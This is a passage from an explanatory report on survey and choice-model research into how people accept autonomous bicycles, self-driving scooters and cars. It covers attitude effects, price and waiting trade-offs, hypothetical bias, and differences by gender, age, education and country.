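where cost is in units of $10 and times are in hours. The other terms include 0.363 for a trip to work, 0.315 for a full-time job, 0.878 for being over 50 and 0.22 for a university education.

Dividing the coefficient for an hour of waiting by the coefficient for $10 of cost shows that respondents disliked an hour's wait about as much as paying an extra $32 (3.75 / 1.17 × $10). The same calculation gives about $40 for an hour of pedalling or walking and about $16 for an hour sitting in a car or on transit. Minute for minute, respondents disliked waiting slightly less than riding, and a ten-minute wait would put them off about as much as an extra $5.30.

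### Adding the attitude

A hybrid choice model estimates the choices and the attitude together. *Hybrid Choice Models* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and colleagues, 2002) was an early discussion of the method's progress and problems, and the method has since become the standard way to include attitudes in models of travel choice. In the US study, the model consists of a structural equation, a measurement model and a term that includes the attitude in the utility.

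The structural equation predicts negative perception, LV for short, from a person's characteristics:

LV = −1.88 + (group coefficients) + σω

Here ω is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ scales it, so two people with the same characteristics can have different attitudes.

The measurement model links the latent variable, negative perception, to the two survey answers through the ordered probit described earlier. The researchers set the scale by fixing the values for the "convenient and fun" item. For the unease item, they estimated a loading of 0.934 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1.75. If they fixed the other item's loading and noise at a size of 1, as is usual, answers about unease follow the latent variable only about half as closely as answers about convenience and fun do (0.934 / 1.75 = 0.53). Negative perception would then be mainly an expectation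 that the bicycle won't be useful or enjoyable, with unease mixed in. In Magdeburg, too, perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of acceptability.

The attitude changes the utility of both autonomous options by

attitude effect = −1.59 × tanh(LV)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Its coefficient here is 1.59, so the effect on utility can't go beyond 1.59 in either direction, however strongly people feel. The curve is steep near zero and nearly flat at the ends, so utility falls by 1.21 when the attitude variable, LV, rises from −1 to 0, but by only 0.32 when it rises from −2 to −1. The researchers chose this curve partly because it made the estimation more stable. The coefficient is almost twelve times its standard error, so the link between attitude and choice is very unlikely to be due to chance.

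### What the group differences are worth

The starting value of −1.88 is for someone whose group variables are all zero, which means a man aged 30 or over who doesn't identify as white, has no university education, has no children at home, has an income of no more than $100,000, and lives outside the ten hottest states. The table shows how each characteristic changes his score. The last column, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how that change alone would affect his odds of choosing an autonomous option, with the random term set to zero.

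| Characteristic | Change in negative perception | Change in odds through attitude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| University education | +0.395 | −8 |
| Woman | +0.310 | −6 |
| White | +0.271 | −5 |
| Under 30 | +0.037 (not significant) | −1 |
| Income over $100,000 | −0.198 | +2 |
| Children at home | −0.494 | +5 |
| Lives in one of the ten hottest states | −0.517 | +5 |

For a white woman with a degree, the score is −1.88 + 0.395 + 0.271 + 0.310, or about −0.90. The attitude effect is 1.52 for the man and 1.14 for her, a difference of 0.376 before rounding. This difference lowers her odds of choosing the bicycle by about 31 percent. Given how respondents weighed money and waiting time, it is equivalent to about $3.20 (0.376 / 1.17 × $10) or six minutes of waiting (0.376 / 3.75 × 60).

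Separately, the three characteristics lower the odds by 8, 6 and 5 percent, a sum of about 19 percent. Together they lower the odds by 31 percent because the woman's score is on a steeper part of the curve.

The woman's score is still below zero, so her attitude makes the bicycle more attractive to her, though by less than the man's does for him. The estimates imply that a respondent with a score of about −1.25 (−1.17 / 0.934, where 1.17 is the item's intercept) would, on average, be neutral about the unease statement. At −0.90, the woman leans slightly towards agreeing that she would feel uneasy meeting an autonomous bicycle, but she probably still thinks that riding one would be convenient and fun. Many people may be in that position, and a survey that asked only about unease would count them as opponents.

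The 31 percent applies to two people in the middle of their groups. People within each group vary, but the paper doesn't report the estimate of σ, which would show by how much. The same shift could cut the odds by as much as 76 percent for someone whose random term brings the score close to zero, but would make almost no difference for a confirmed enthusiast.

The 31 percent also leaves out these characteristics' direct effects on choices. A university education lowers the bicycle's utility by a further 0.22, independently of the measured attitude. Groups also feel differently about the alternatives. White respondents, for example, were less attracted to cars and more attracted to walking than others were, by 0.477 in each case. With these terms included, the woman's odds of choosing the bicycle are about 11 percent lower than the man's when the alternative is a car and about 73 percent lower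 when it is walking, so how much her attitude matters in practice depends on how she would otherwise travel.

Age has a larger effect than any of these. Being over 50 lowers the bicycle's utility by 0.878, more than twice the gap between the man and the woman, and raises the car's by the same amount. Older people might be more uneasy, but the model can't show this because its structural equation has a term for people under 30 and none for people over 50. Any extra unease they have would be included in the 0.878.

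### Price and waiting

Coretti Sanchez and Larson used the model to predict the share of trips people would make by autonomous bicycle, alone or combined with transit, at different prices and wait times. The shares are of all trips in US urban areas of more than 200,000 people with access to transit, including trips too long to cycle. The last column shows how much utility a 15-minute ride loses compared with one at the lowest price and shortest wait.

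| Price per minute | Wait (minutes) | Predicted share of trips (%) | Utility lost on a 15-minute ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1 | 22.8 | – |
| $0.40 | 7 | 11 | 0.90 |
| $1.50 | 15 | 1.6 | 3.33 |

The attitude gap between the man and the woman, 0.38, is about two-fifths of the difference between the best service and the middling one. If a person has an 11 percent chance of taking an autonomous bicycle, a 31 percent cut in the odds would lower it to about 8 percent. Raising the price and the wait from the middling service's levels to the worst one's lowers the chance far more.

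Attitude may matter more for individuals than a comparison of two groups suggests. The difference in utility between the most enthusiastic and most hostile people the model allows is 3.18, almost as much as between the best service and the worst, and it would take a discount of about $27 to offset it. Few people are likely to be at either end, but no realistic price would be low enough to make up for a strongly negative attitude. The researchers didn't simulate how the shares would change if everyone's attitude improved, which would have answered the question more directly.

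A high share of trips by autonomous bicycle isn't necessarily the goal. In the cheapest and quickest scenario, the share of trips by car falls from 84.4 to 68.6 percent, but many other riders switch from walking and public transit. A one-minute wait also requires a large fleet that spends much of the day idle. In the worst case, with bicycles that last only a year, greenhouse gas emissions rise by more than 32 percent. In the main scenarios, the largest cut in emissions is about 3.6 percent, with a seven-minute wait. People who already cycle rarely switch in any scenario, since their own bicycles are free to ride and they don't have to wait for them.

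### How much better the model predicts with attitude in it

If unease strongly affected choices, a model that includes attitude should predict them noticeably better than one that doesn't. Coretti Sanchez and Larson tested this by dividing their data into five parts and predicting the choices in each part with models estimated on the other four. They compared the hybrid model with a plain logit and with a mixed logit, which lets liking for the bicycle and sensitivity to price vary from person to person without trying to explain why.

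| Accuracy | Plain logit | Mixed logit | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ways of travelling | 0.653 | 0.644 | 0.664 |
| Autonomous bicycle alone | 0.466 | 0.611 | 0.432 |
| Autonomous bicycle with transit | 0.265 | 0.236 | 0.315 |
| Car | 0.866 | 0.793 | 0.854 |
| Taxi | 0.672 | 0.639 | 0.737 |

Adding attitude raised the model's average accuracy by only 0.011, less than the variation between fifths of the data. Accuracy fell for cars and for autonomous bicycles used alone, although the researchers call the improvement modest but consistent across ways of travelling. Accuracy rose most for taxis, whose utility doesn't include attitude. The model did get better at predicting who would combine an autonomous bicycle with transit.

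The mixed logit was by far the best at predicting choices of an autonomous bicycle alone, but the worst at predicting the bicycles' overall share, with an average error of almost 8 percentage points. Its estimates suggest that people's liking for the bicycle varies a lot for reasons the model can't identify. One standard deviation of this variation is worth about $6 a ride at the average sensitivity to price, nearly twice the difference that attitudes make between the man and the woman in the example.

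Other researchers have had similar results with hybrid models. In *How, when and why integrated choice and latent variable models*, Vij and Walker (2016) showed that researchers can often reduce a hybrid model to one without latent variables that fits the choices at least as well. In *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, Vij and Hess (2025) compared the methods on surveys about working from home and COVID-19 vaccines. They found that full hybrid models explained little more than simpler ones and took much more computing.

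Vij and Hess propose sorting people into a few classes by their choices and then looking at how each class answered the attitude questions. For autonomous bicycles, this could show whether people who refused the bicycle at every price were uneasy about it or just didn't find it convenient, without first merging their answers about unease and convenience into one score.

The predicted shares also depend on a fairly small number of people. Drivers made up about 23 percent of the sample (some 166 respondents), but they count for 78.5 percent after weighting. Weighting also raises the proportion of people with incomes over $100,000 from 17 to 52 percent. A few unusual drivers could therefore noticeably change the predicted share of 22.8 percent.

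The labels in the paper's table of weights are in the wrong order. The table gives cycling 78.5 percent of bikeable trips and cars 13.4 percent, while the text gives cars 78 percent and walking 14 percent. The text must be right, since Americans don't make four-fifths of their bikeable trips by bicycle, and the order of the numbers matches the one used elsewhere in the paper. Also, six choices by 730 people make 4,380 observations, but the paper reports 4,446 for the hybrid model, which would need 741 people. The difference is too small to affect the results much.

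### Attitude and choice can influence each other

The model treats attitude as a cause of choice, but the survey can't confirm this. Respondents rated the statements after making their six choices. Someone who had just turned down the autonomous bicycle six times might well deny that it would be convenient and fun, if only to seem consistent. Part of the 1.59 could therefore come from choices affecting stated attitudes. Asking half the sample about attitudes first would have shown how large that part is.

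Chorus and Kroesen (2014) argue more generally that planners shouldn't treat attitudes as targets for policy when a survey measures them only once and people's choices may have influenced them. Such a survey compares different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's attitude changes. A city therefore can't conclude from the model that a campaign to reassure people would attract riders to autonomous bicycles, although the model may still help estimate how demand would change with the makeup of the population.

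Attitudes also didn't always match choices in the study. People with children at home and people with high incomes had less negative perceptions than others, yet both groups were underrepresented among respondents who chose an autonomous bicycle. A parent might like the idea but need to take a child along, which is hard on a bicycle built for one person.

### Scooters that come when called

Another test is to tell only some people that a vehicle drives itself, then compare how often each group picks it. Zou (2023) did this with shared e-scooters in *Evaluation of new vehicle technologies and new mobility services*. In December 2021, Zou surveyed Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The final model used 8,808 choices by 1,753 people.

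As in the bicycle study, Zou based the choices on a recent trip. For trips under two miles, respondents compared a scooter, a dockless e-bike and a docked e-bike with the way they had travelled. For longer trips, they were offered a scooter combined with transit, and for trips of two to five miles, a scooter alone was also an option. A random half of respondents saw scooters that would drive themselves to the user, with a wait of up to five minutes, while the other half saw scooters they would have to walk to.

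Other things being equal, the self-driving scooter's utility was 0.23 higher, which would raise the odds of choosing it by about a quarter. But the standard error was 0.16 (p = 0.15), so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly an 8 percent cut in the odds to a 70 percent rise. Automation is therefore unlikely to put many riders off, though the result doesn't show that it attracts them. This evidence is in one way stronger than the hybrid model's, because people were randomly assigned to see the self-driving version.

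The clearer advantage is that people can wait for a scooter instead of walking to one. Each minute of walking lowered a scooter's utility by 0.11, and each minute of waiting lowered it by only 0.04. Zou concludes that summoning should make scooters more attractive as long as they travel at walking speed or faster and start no farther away than the ones people would walk to. In both studies, a minute of waiting bothered people somewhat less than a minute of riding the vehicle, although in the bicycle study it bothered them about twice as much as a minute in a car or on transit.

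When bike lanes covered more than 80 percent of the route, the odds of choosing a small vehicle over a car were 35 percent higher. The effect on utility, 0.30, is equivalent to nearly three minutes less walking. It was larger and far less uncertain than the estimated effect of automation. Heavy rain had a larger effect than either, cutting the odds by about 71 percent.

Riders' observed behavior supports the result on bike lanes. *How Infrastructure and Streetscape Shape E-Scooter Route Choice* (2026) reports that on-street bicycle infrastructure is central to which route riders take, based on satellite tracking data from shared scooters in Washington, DC.

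Protected lanes mattered most on major roads with heavy traffic, while riders were comfortable on residential streets without any lanes. The data cover scooters that people ride themselves, and they show which routes riders take, not whether people would choose a scooter. Still, the riders made these choices on real streets and faced the consequences.

If bike lanes make people more willing to order an autonomous bicycle, operators of self-driving fleets will want to work where there are lanes. Their empty vehicles will then travel among cyclists, some of whom may feel uneasy about meeting them.

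### Hypothetical bias

Nobody in either choice study paid for a ride or waited for a vehicle. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) distinguishes stated preferences, which researchers learn by asking people what they would choose, from revealed preferences, which they learn by observing real choices. Hypothetical bias is the difference between the two.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than fifty studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Of the 14 studies on transport, 12 found significant bias. The other two examined how pedestrians choose a route in an evacuation, with no money involved. In health research, most studies found little or no bias.

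People often say they would pay more than they really do, but several transport studies found the opposite bias. In a US congestion-pricing project, drivers valued the time they saved more highly in practice than in surveys. In one laboratory experiment, people valued avoiding an unexpected wait only 70 percent as much when the wait was hypothetical as when they had to sit through it. If respondents in the bicycle study underestimated their dislike of waiting by as much, the six-minute attitude gap would shrink to about four minutes, and the predicted shares for the slower services would be too high.

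According to Haghani and colleagues, many studies find bias in how often people choose a product at all, but not in how they trade one feature against another. In an experiment with beef steaks, for example, people overstated how likely they were to buy one but valued the steaks about right relative to one another. In an experiment on donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people opted in when no money changed hands.

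The 22.8 percent is therefore the least reliable of the main figures for autonomous bicycles, because it depends on how many people would give up their usual way of travelling. The estimated trade-off between waiting time and price is probably sounder, and so is the finding that demand falls steeply as either one increases. The $3.20 is somewhere in between, because it relies on the price coefficient, which reflects a trade-off, but also on respondents' attitude towards something they had never seen.

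Some studies that Haghani and colleagues review suggest that people overstate their willingness to pay for things that make them look good, which could well include an environmentally friendly bicycle. In another study, a choice experiment accurately predicted market shares at first, but the shares later moved in ways the experiment couldn't reproduce. A one-off survey can't account for what people learn by using a product. Unease could likewise fade after a few uneventful rides, or grow after a bad one.

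Haghani (2021), in the second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviews ways to reduce the bias, including "cheap talk" (warning respondents about the bias before they choose), asking them to swear to answer truthfully, reminding them of their budget, and building the choices around a real trip. Haghani recommends that every choice experiment use at least one. Both the bicycle study and the scooter study used a real trip, which should have helped respondents picture the choice. But this method doesn't guarantee less bias. In one laboratory experiment on the value of time, referring people to a real experience lowered their valuations, which would increase the bias wherever hypothetical valuations are already too low.

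## Which groups report more concern?

Women, older people, and people with less education or income report more concern about self-driving cars. These gaps are mostly modest, and a majority of people almost everywhere are uneasy. Bishop found that few Americans of any age range, income level or region would feel comfortable riding in a driverless car. Studies of small vehicles have found only part of this pattern.

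In the table, "adopters" are respondents in the US study by Coretti Sanchez and Larson who chose an autonomous bicycle, alone or with transit, for a hypothetical trip.

| Characteristic | Self-driving cars | Small self-driving vehicles | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | More concern, by about 0.3 standard deviations | US bicycles: more negative. German cargo bikes: no significant gap | Partly |
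| Older people, compared with younger | More concern, by about 0.3 standard deviations over 40 years | US bicycles: no gap in attitude between under-30s and the rest, but over-50s choose them less | Partly |
| More education | Less concern; Americans with a graduate degree are about three times as likely to be comfortable as those with a high school education or less | US bicycles: degree holders more negative | No |
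| Higher income | Less concern | US bicycles: less negative, but under-represented among adopters | Partly |
| White people, compared with others | Little evidence | US bicycles: more negative | Unclear |
| Children at home | Little evidence | US bicycles: less negative, but under-represented among adopters | Unclear |
| Country | Average of 57 percent uncomfortable in 29 countries, with wide differences | Apparently no comparison yet | Unclear |
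| Cyclists, compared with car drivers | Mixed | German cargo bikes: slightly more accepting | Unclear |

### Three ways a group can differ

One group may order fewer autonomous bicycles than another because its members think less of the vehicle, which their attitude scores will show. Or they may like it as much as anyone else but have a practical reason to travel differently, which researchers can capture with a separate term in the choice equation. The gap may also come from who took part in the study and what trips they make, and have little to do with group membership.

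Parents are the best case for telling these apart. In the US study, people with children at home had a clearly less negative attitude than others (−0.494). The choice model has a term for children only in the equations for walking and transit, where having children lowers the utility of each by 0.328. Even before attitude is included, the model therefore predicts that parents have about 39 percent higher odds than others of choosing an autonomous bicycle over walking. Yet parents were under-represented among adopters.

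An invented example shows how both can be true. Of 100 parents, 80 describe a car trip and 20 a trip on foot or by transit. Of 100 people without children, 40 describe a car trip and 60 a trip on foot or by transit. Among drivers, 10 percent of parents and 8 percent of people without children switch to the autonomous bicycle. Among walkers and transit users, 40 percent of parents and 35 percent of people without children switch. Parents are more willing to switch in both groups, but only 16 of them do, compared with about 24 people without children, because more parents drive and drivers switch less often.

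Something like this probably happened in the study. Its comparison of adopters with the full sample is a weighted count that doesn't adjust for anything else, and parents' trips may well differ from other people's. Respondents were more likely to drive for errands, for instance. Coretti Sanchez and Larson point to caregiving, safety worries and physical effort, and suggest designs that can carry cargo or a child. That is sensible, but they generally added a term to the model only when it significantly improved the fit, so if parents had a strong separate reluctance, the model would probably include a term for it.

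Full-time workers are the reverse case. Their separate term lowers the bicycle's utility by 0.315, and they are still over-represented among adopters.

Screening can also hide differences between groups. If women or older people are more likely to be unable to ride a bicycle, the US survey screened out the members of those groups with the most reason to say no, so its results understate how much those groups differ from everyone else.

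### Women and men

In research on self-driving cars, the gap between women's and men's acceptance is fairly consistent. In Magdeburg, women's acceptability score for autonomous driving was 0.17 points below men's, or 0.31 standard deviations. Among the Belgian drivers whom Tennant and colleagues surveyed in 2016, the difference was about 0.30 standard deviations. With a gap of this size, a randomly chosen woman would be less accepting than a randomly chosen man about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap.

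Batur and Pendyala also found American men more comfortable than women. Experience could explain some of this gap, since 10.2 percent of men and 4.1 percent of women had ridden in a self-driving car. Nearly 72 percent of past riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. If riding caused all of that 51-point difference, men's greater experience would account for about 3 points (0.061 × 51) of the gender gap in comfort. The real contribution is probably smaller, because people who were already comfortable are more likely to have taken a ride.

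The two main studies of small vehicles had different results on gender. Kastner and colleagues found no difference between men and women for autonomous cargo bikes, whereas women in the US study had a more negative attitude than men towards autonomous bicycles (+0.31).

"No difference" in Magdeburg means no significant difference, and the paper doesn't give the two averages. With about 550 people of each sex, a gap of about 0.065 points would be significant if answers varied as much as they did for autonomous driving. The observed gap for cargo bikes must therefore have been smaller than that, well under half the gap for autonomous driving. The true gap could be somewhat larger than the observed one, but the German result doesn't seem to be just a small sample failing to detect a difference.

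The US gap is also smaller than it seems. A difference of 0.31 in negative perception shifts answers to the unease statement by at most 0.17 standard deviations (0.934 × 0.31 / 1.75), about half the gap in the car studies.

More important, the final model has no separate term for women in its choice equations. The software estimates attitudes and choices together, so if women turned the bicycle down because of traffic or luggage, some of that reluctance would be counted in the attitude score. People in Magdeburg judged whether the city should introduce a cargo trike, which they could support without wanting to ride it. This difference may explain most of the disagreement.

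In a third study, *Autonomous delivery vehicles to fight the spread of Covid-19*, Kapser, Abdelrahman and Bernecker (2021) surveyed 501 people in Germany online and compared what predicts men's and women's intentions to use the vehicles. They found that trust in technology, perceived risk, price sensitivity and expected enjoyment, among other things, predicted intention, and that some predictors were significant only for women. That alone doesn't show that those predictors matter more for women than for men. Suppose an effect is 0.20 for women and 0.12 for men, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the women's effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.11, which could easily be chance.

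### Why women report more concern

One explanation is emotional. Hohenberger, Spörrle and Welpe (2016), in *How and why do men and women differ...*, a study of people's readiness to ride in self-driving cars, proposed that women expect to feel more anxiety and less pleasure in such a car, and are less willing to use one for that reason. They tested this in Germany with a mediation model, which splits a gap into the part that runs through other variables and a remainder:

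total gap = (gap in anxiety × effect of anxiety) + (gap in pleasure × effect of pleasure) + remainder

In an invented example, women score 0.4 points higher than men on anxiety, and each point of anxiety lowers willingness by 0.5, so anxiety accounts for 0.20 of the gap in willingness. Women also score 0.2 lower on pleasure, and each point of pleasure raises willingness by 0.5, so pleasure accounts for another 0.10. That leaves 0.05 of a total gap of 0.35 to explain. Hohenberger and colleagues found that both emotions accounted for part of the actual gap, and that the difference in anxiety was largest among younger people.

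The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since people may report anxiety about a car partly because they don't want to use it.

Independent research supports the idea that pleasure matters, but does not show that it explains the gap between men and women. Soto, Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2023), in *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation*, analyzed a 2019 survey of 3,723 Californians and found that expected enjoyment was the strongest influence on whether people preferred owning a self-driving car to using a shared one. One of the two statements they used to measure enjoyment was about not missing "the joy of driving and being in control". Users of an autonomous bicycle don't have to give up that joy or control, because they still do the riding themselves.

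Another explanation is that men and women perceive the same level of risk but women worry about it more. Kastner and colleagues take this from a 2016 study of young road users by Cordellieri and colleagues. It would fit the Magdeburg results if people thought a cargo bike posed so little risk that there was little to worry about. But the Magdeburg paper doesn't test this explanation, since it reports no separate measures of perceived risk and worry.

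Kastner and colleagues also suspect that stereotypes play a small part, because the gap between men and women appeared for autonomous driving and not for the bikes. They cite research showing that car advertisements favor men and that children picture drivers as male by the age of ten. If respondents thought of cars when they heard "autonomous driving", these stereotypes could have made men's and women's answers differ more, while a cargo bike might evoke them less. The evidence is indirect, but the explanation fits what they found.

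Concern about cycling safety is the most plausible explanation for the gender gap over autonomous bicycles in the US, though it can't explain the gap for cars. In the US study's follow-up survey about hypothetical trips, women's odds of saying they would cycle were 24 percent lower than men's for comparable trips, on a question unrelated to automation. The researchers cite earlier work in which worries about safety, physical effort and caring for others kept women from cycling. Women in the US who avoid cycling in traffic have little reason to find an autonomous bicycle convenient and fun, however well it drives itself.

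There may be more than one gender gap. Anxiety about handing over control could matter most in a car, and fear of traffic could matter most on a bicycle. Neither is much evidence about women who meet an empty bicycle on a path. The Magdeburg result is the only one here that comes close to that situation, and it shows no gap.

### Age

Older people are warier of self-driving cars. Among the Belgian drivers, a forty-year age gap made about as much difference as sex did. Batur and Pendyala found that younger Americans were more comfortable with the cars, and that 12.8 percent of those aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 percent of those over 65.

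In the US bicycle study, being under 30 made no difference to attitude, but people over 50 chose the bicycle much less often. Their reluctance is partly practical, since they also had 23 percent lower odds of considering a trip suitable for cycling, nearly the same reduction as for women. In the Netherlands, *Drivers and barriers to integrating shared micromobility with public transport* (2025) sorted people by their attitudes to ordinary shared vehicles and named two of its six groups "Older apprehensive sharers" and "Young eager adopters". Those vehicles don't drive themselves, so attitudes differ by age even without automation.

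Older people may still be more uneasy. The attitude equation has no separate term for them, and only about a fifth of the respondents aged 30 or over were over 50, so any extra concern in that group would be diluted to about a fifth of its size. The estimate for people under 30 (0.037, with a standard error of 0.059) is uncertain enough that people over 50 could be about 0.4 points more negative than younger adults, a larger gap than the one between women and men. The study had roughly 109 people over 50, all of them able to cycle and willing to answer surveys online, so it provides little evidence about people such as a wary 75-year-old on a shared path.

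### Education, income and ethnicity

The studies disagree most sharply about education. Batur and Pendyala found that people with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to be comfortable as people with a high school education or less, including when walking or biking near a self-driving car. This fits Bishop's finding that discomfort is common everywhere, since only about one American in four is comfortable. But university graduates were more negative about autonomous bicycles (+0.395), and they were less likely to choose one even after accounting for their attitude.

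Coretti Sanchez and Larson suggest that educated people may be more critical of new technologies. That is hard to believe as a general rule given the car results, and Americans with more education have also been more willing to accept automated parcel delivery.

A better explanation may lie in the attitude score itself, which mostly reflects whether people expect the bicycle to be convenient and fun. Graduates had 12 percent lower odds of considering a trip suitable for cycling, so they may doubt the bicycle's benefits more than they feel uneasy about it.

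The sample probably matters too. About 69 percent of the respondents had a degree, compared with 31 percent after weighting to match the national travel survey. Those without degrees lived in cities near public transit and had signed up to take online surveys for money, so they may have been much more open to new technology than other Americans without degrees. If the survey missed the wariest people in this group, the usual gap in concern by education could shrink or reverse.

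Experience also widens the gap between education groups for cars, which it can't yet do for bicycles. Some 18.1 percent of Americans with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. By the same rough calculation as for men and women, that could account for up to 8 points of difference in comfort.

Americans with higher incomes are more comfortable with self-driving cars, and people earning over $100,000 were also slightly less negative about autonomous bicycles (−0.198). But people in this group were under-represented among adopters, perhaps because they have more convenient ways to travel.

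White respondents were more negative than others (+0.271) and under-represented among adopters. The study compared them with everyone else combined, so it can't show whether Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans differ from one another. There is little comparable research on cars, and Bishop's summary covers age, income and region but not race.

This profile is nearly the opposite of that of today's American bike-share users, who are disproportionately white, highly educated men with higher incomes. Coretti Sanchez and Larson's predictions assumed that autonomous bicycles would be equally available throughout urban areas. An operator that started in wealthy districts would probably attract the same kinds of people who use bike-sharing now, whatever people's attitudes.

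### Country

Differences between countries are easy to underrate. Bautista and colleagues put them at 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars and two other uses of AI. For a yes-or-no answer, researchers usually calculate that share as

share = s² / (s² + π²/3)

where s is the standard deviation between countries, measured in log odds (the logarithm of the odds). A share of 6 percent gives an s of about 0.46. With an average of 57 percent uncomfortable, a country one standard deviation above the average would have about 68 percent uncomfortable, and a country one below would have about 46. That is a gap of 22 points. The gap between men and women in the car studies, put on the same footing, would be about 12 points and would explain only about 2 percent of the variation. Both percentages are low because individuals differ so much.

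Some of the spread may be due to timing. The national surveys took place between late 2022 and early 2026, when robotaxis went from a curiosity to an ordinary service in several cities.

Britain was not among the 29 countries. YouGov found 73 percent of Britons uneasy about driverless cars in November 2026, but its question and answer scale differ, so the figure can't be compared directly with the international results. There are no comparable international figures for small vehicles. The Magdeburg and US studies used different questions about different vehicles, so their averages can't be used to compare concern in Germany and the US.

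### Cyclists, drivers and Indian two-wheeler riders

People's usual way of travelling probably affects how they see a vehicle that uses cycle paths, but the evidence is patchy. In Magdeburg, cyclists were more accepting of autonomous cargo bikes than car drivers were, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Kastner and colleagues think that switching to one from a bicycle is a smaller step than switching from a car. The survey grouped people by the kind of road user they identified with most, not by how often they cycled, so the groups only loosely reflect how people travel.

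Keen cyclists were slightly less accepting of autonomous driving in general, which the researchers attributed to competition for road space. That competition might also turn some cyclists against cargo bikes once a fleet was using their lanes. Surprisingly, people who thought cars should have priority were slightly more accepting of the bikes. Kastner and colleagues guess that these respondents were thinking of how useful cars are and saw the bike as a possible substitute.

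National polls include too few cyclists to show reliably whether they are more concerned than other people. Only 10 percent of the Americans in YouGov's transportation survey, about 215 of more than two thousand, rode a bicycle or scooter for transport at least once a month. Any figure for that group alone could be off by almost 7 points either way.

The Dutch study suggests that enthusiasm for shared vehicles doesn't remove worry either. The main barriers for its most positive group, the "Shared mobility positives", were finding a vehicle and the danger or stress of riding e-mopeds. Automation could make vehicles easier to find but wouldn't make riding them less dangerous or stressful. Less willing groups, including a car-oriented one, also had trouble with ease of use and digital skills, so a bicycle summoned by app would probably put them off too.

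Nearly all of this research concerns Europeans and Americans, few of whom depend on two-wheelers, as many people in India do. Datta, Sankeerthana and Kadali (2024), in *Do two-wheeler riders propel towards autonomous driving?*, interviewed 1,800 people face to face in five districts of the Indian state of Telangana and used 1,673 responses, from two-wheeler riders and experts. They asked about adopting or buying a four-wheeled self-driving car. Most of the two-wheelers were scooters, mopeds and motorcycles.

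Among middle-aged and older riders, trust and perceived risk influenced interest in the cars more than expected benefits did. In Magdeburg, by contrast, perceived benefit was the strongest predictor for both technologies. Datta and colleagues also used a random forest, which combines many decision trees built on random parts of the data. The results indicated that bicycle riders had medium to low trust in the cars. Riders' sense of risk depended most on how easy they thought the cars would be to use.

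Datta and colleagues cite research by Pammer and colleagues that seems to find the opposite: motorcyclists and cyclists are more likely to adopt self-driving cars because the software can detect vulnerable road users. Both findings could be right. By one estimate the researchers quote, motorcyclists are 20 to 45 times as likely to die per kilometer as car drivers. Someone facing that danger could welcome a machine that never overlooks a motorcycle, or could doubt that a machine will do so in crowded traffic without lanes.

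The Indian survey can't show whether riders are more concerned than drivers, because everyone in its public sample rode a two-wheeler. Datta and colleagues also say that they collected data for the two lowest levels of automation, cruise control and partial steering, in which a person still drives. Distrust of a car that helps its driver is different from distrust of a riderless bicycle. Many people in India already ride in mixed traffic, so most of those who would encounter such a bicycle would be on two wheels themselves, and nobody seems to have asked them about it yet.

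## What lies behind the concern?

People who worry about self-driving vehicles mostly say they doubt that the machine can handle unexpected events, while people who accept the vehicles mostly expect some benefit from them. It is harder to show that these beliefs cause the attitudes, because most researchers ask about both in one questionnaire and look for correlations. The best evidence of cause comes from passengers on an automated bus in Florida, whose opinions worsened after rough rides. Apparently nobody has run a comparable study of autonomous bicycles on real streets, so researchers have to draw conclusions about them from buses, cars and ordinary shared scooters.

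### Models of acceptance

Researchers in this field usually borrow Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model, which was developed for computers at work. It predicts that people will want to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (Nazari, Noruzoliaee and Mohammadian, 2023) describes a team that extended the model to self-driving cars by adding trust, safety risk and privacy risk. The team interviewed 216 drivers face to face and found that initial trust had the largest effect on attitudes. Drivers trusted the cars more if they thought them useful and not too risky.

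In 2003, Venkatesh and colleagues merged Davis's model with several rivals to form the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It predicts intention to use a technology from performance expectancy (how much people expect it to help them), effort expectancy (how easy they expect it to be) and social influence (whether people around them favor it). Practical conditions, such as owning a smartphone, affect whether they go on to use it. A 2012 version adds enjoyment, price and habit. In its simplest form, the model is a weighted sum:

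intention = b₁ × performance expectancy + b₂ × effort expectancy + b₃ × social influence + b₄ × enjoyment + … + error

Researchers estimate the weights from survey answers and compare them to see which predictor is strongest.

In *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Nordhoff (2020) tested UTAUT on people who had encountered automated shuttles in traffic in Berlin or in Trikala, Greece. Enjoyment was the strongest predictor of intention to use the shuttles, followed by performance expectancy and social influence. Another of Nordhoff's studies added compatibility, meaning how well the vehicles fit a person's travel needs and routines, which became the strongest predictor. A vehicle that fits someone's routine is usually also useful to them, so compatibility may have absorbed some of the effect of performance expectancy. Which predictor is strongest therefore depends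 partly on which others the model includes.

These models leave a lot unexplained. Bellone, Ismailogullari and colleagues (2021), in *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport*, cite a study of 349 people who had ridden in automated vehicles in La Rochelle and Lausanne, where an acceptance model explained only 22 percent of the variation in their intention to use them. They suspect the model did poorly because it left out comfort on board and the feeling of safety. The Magdeburg regression for cargo bikes explained about twice as much, although its questions about benefit and acceptability overlapped.

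Nordhoff's own multi-level model describes acceptance as a process with four stages. People first encounter automated vehicles, then form an attitude towards them, then decide to adopt or reject them, and finally use them. Individual characteristics such as age, personality and travel habits influence this process, as do three kinds of belief:

- practical ones, such as whether the vehicle is useful and easy to use,
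- emotional and social ones, such as whether it is enjoyable and whether friends approve,
- moral ones, such as whether it benefits society.

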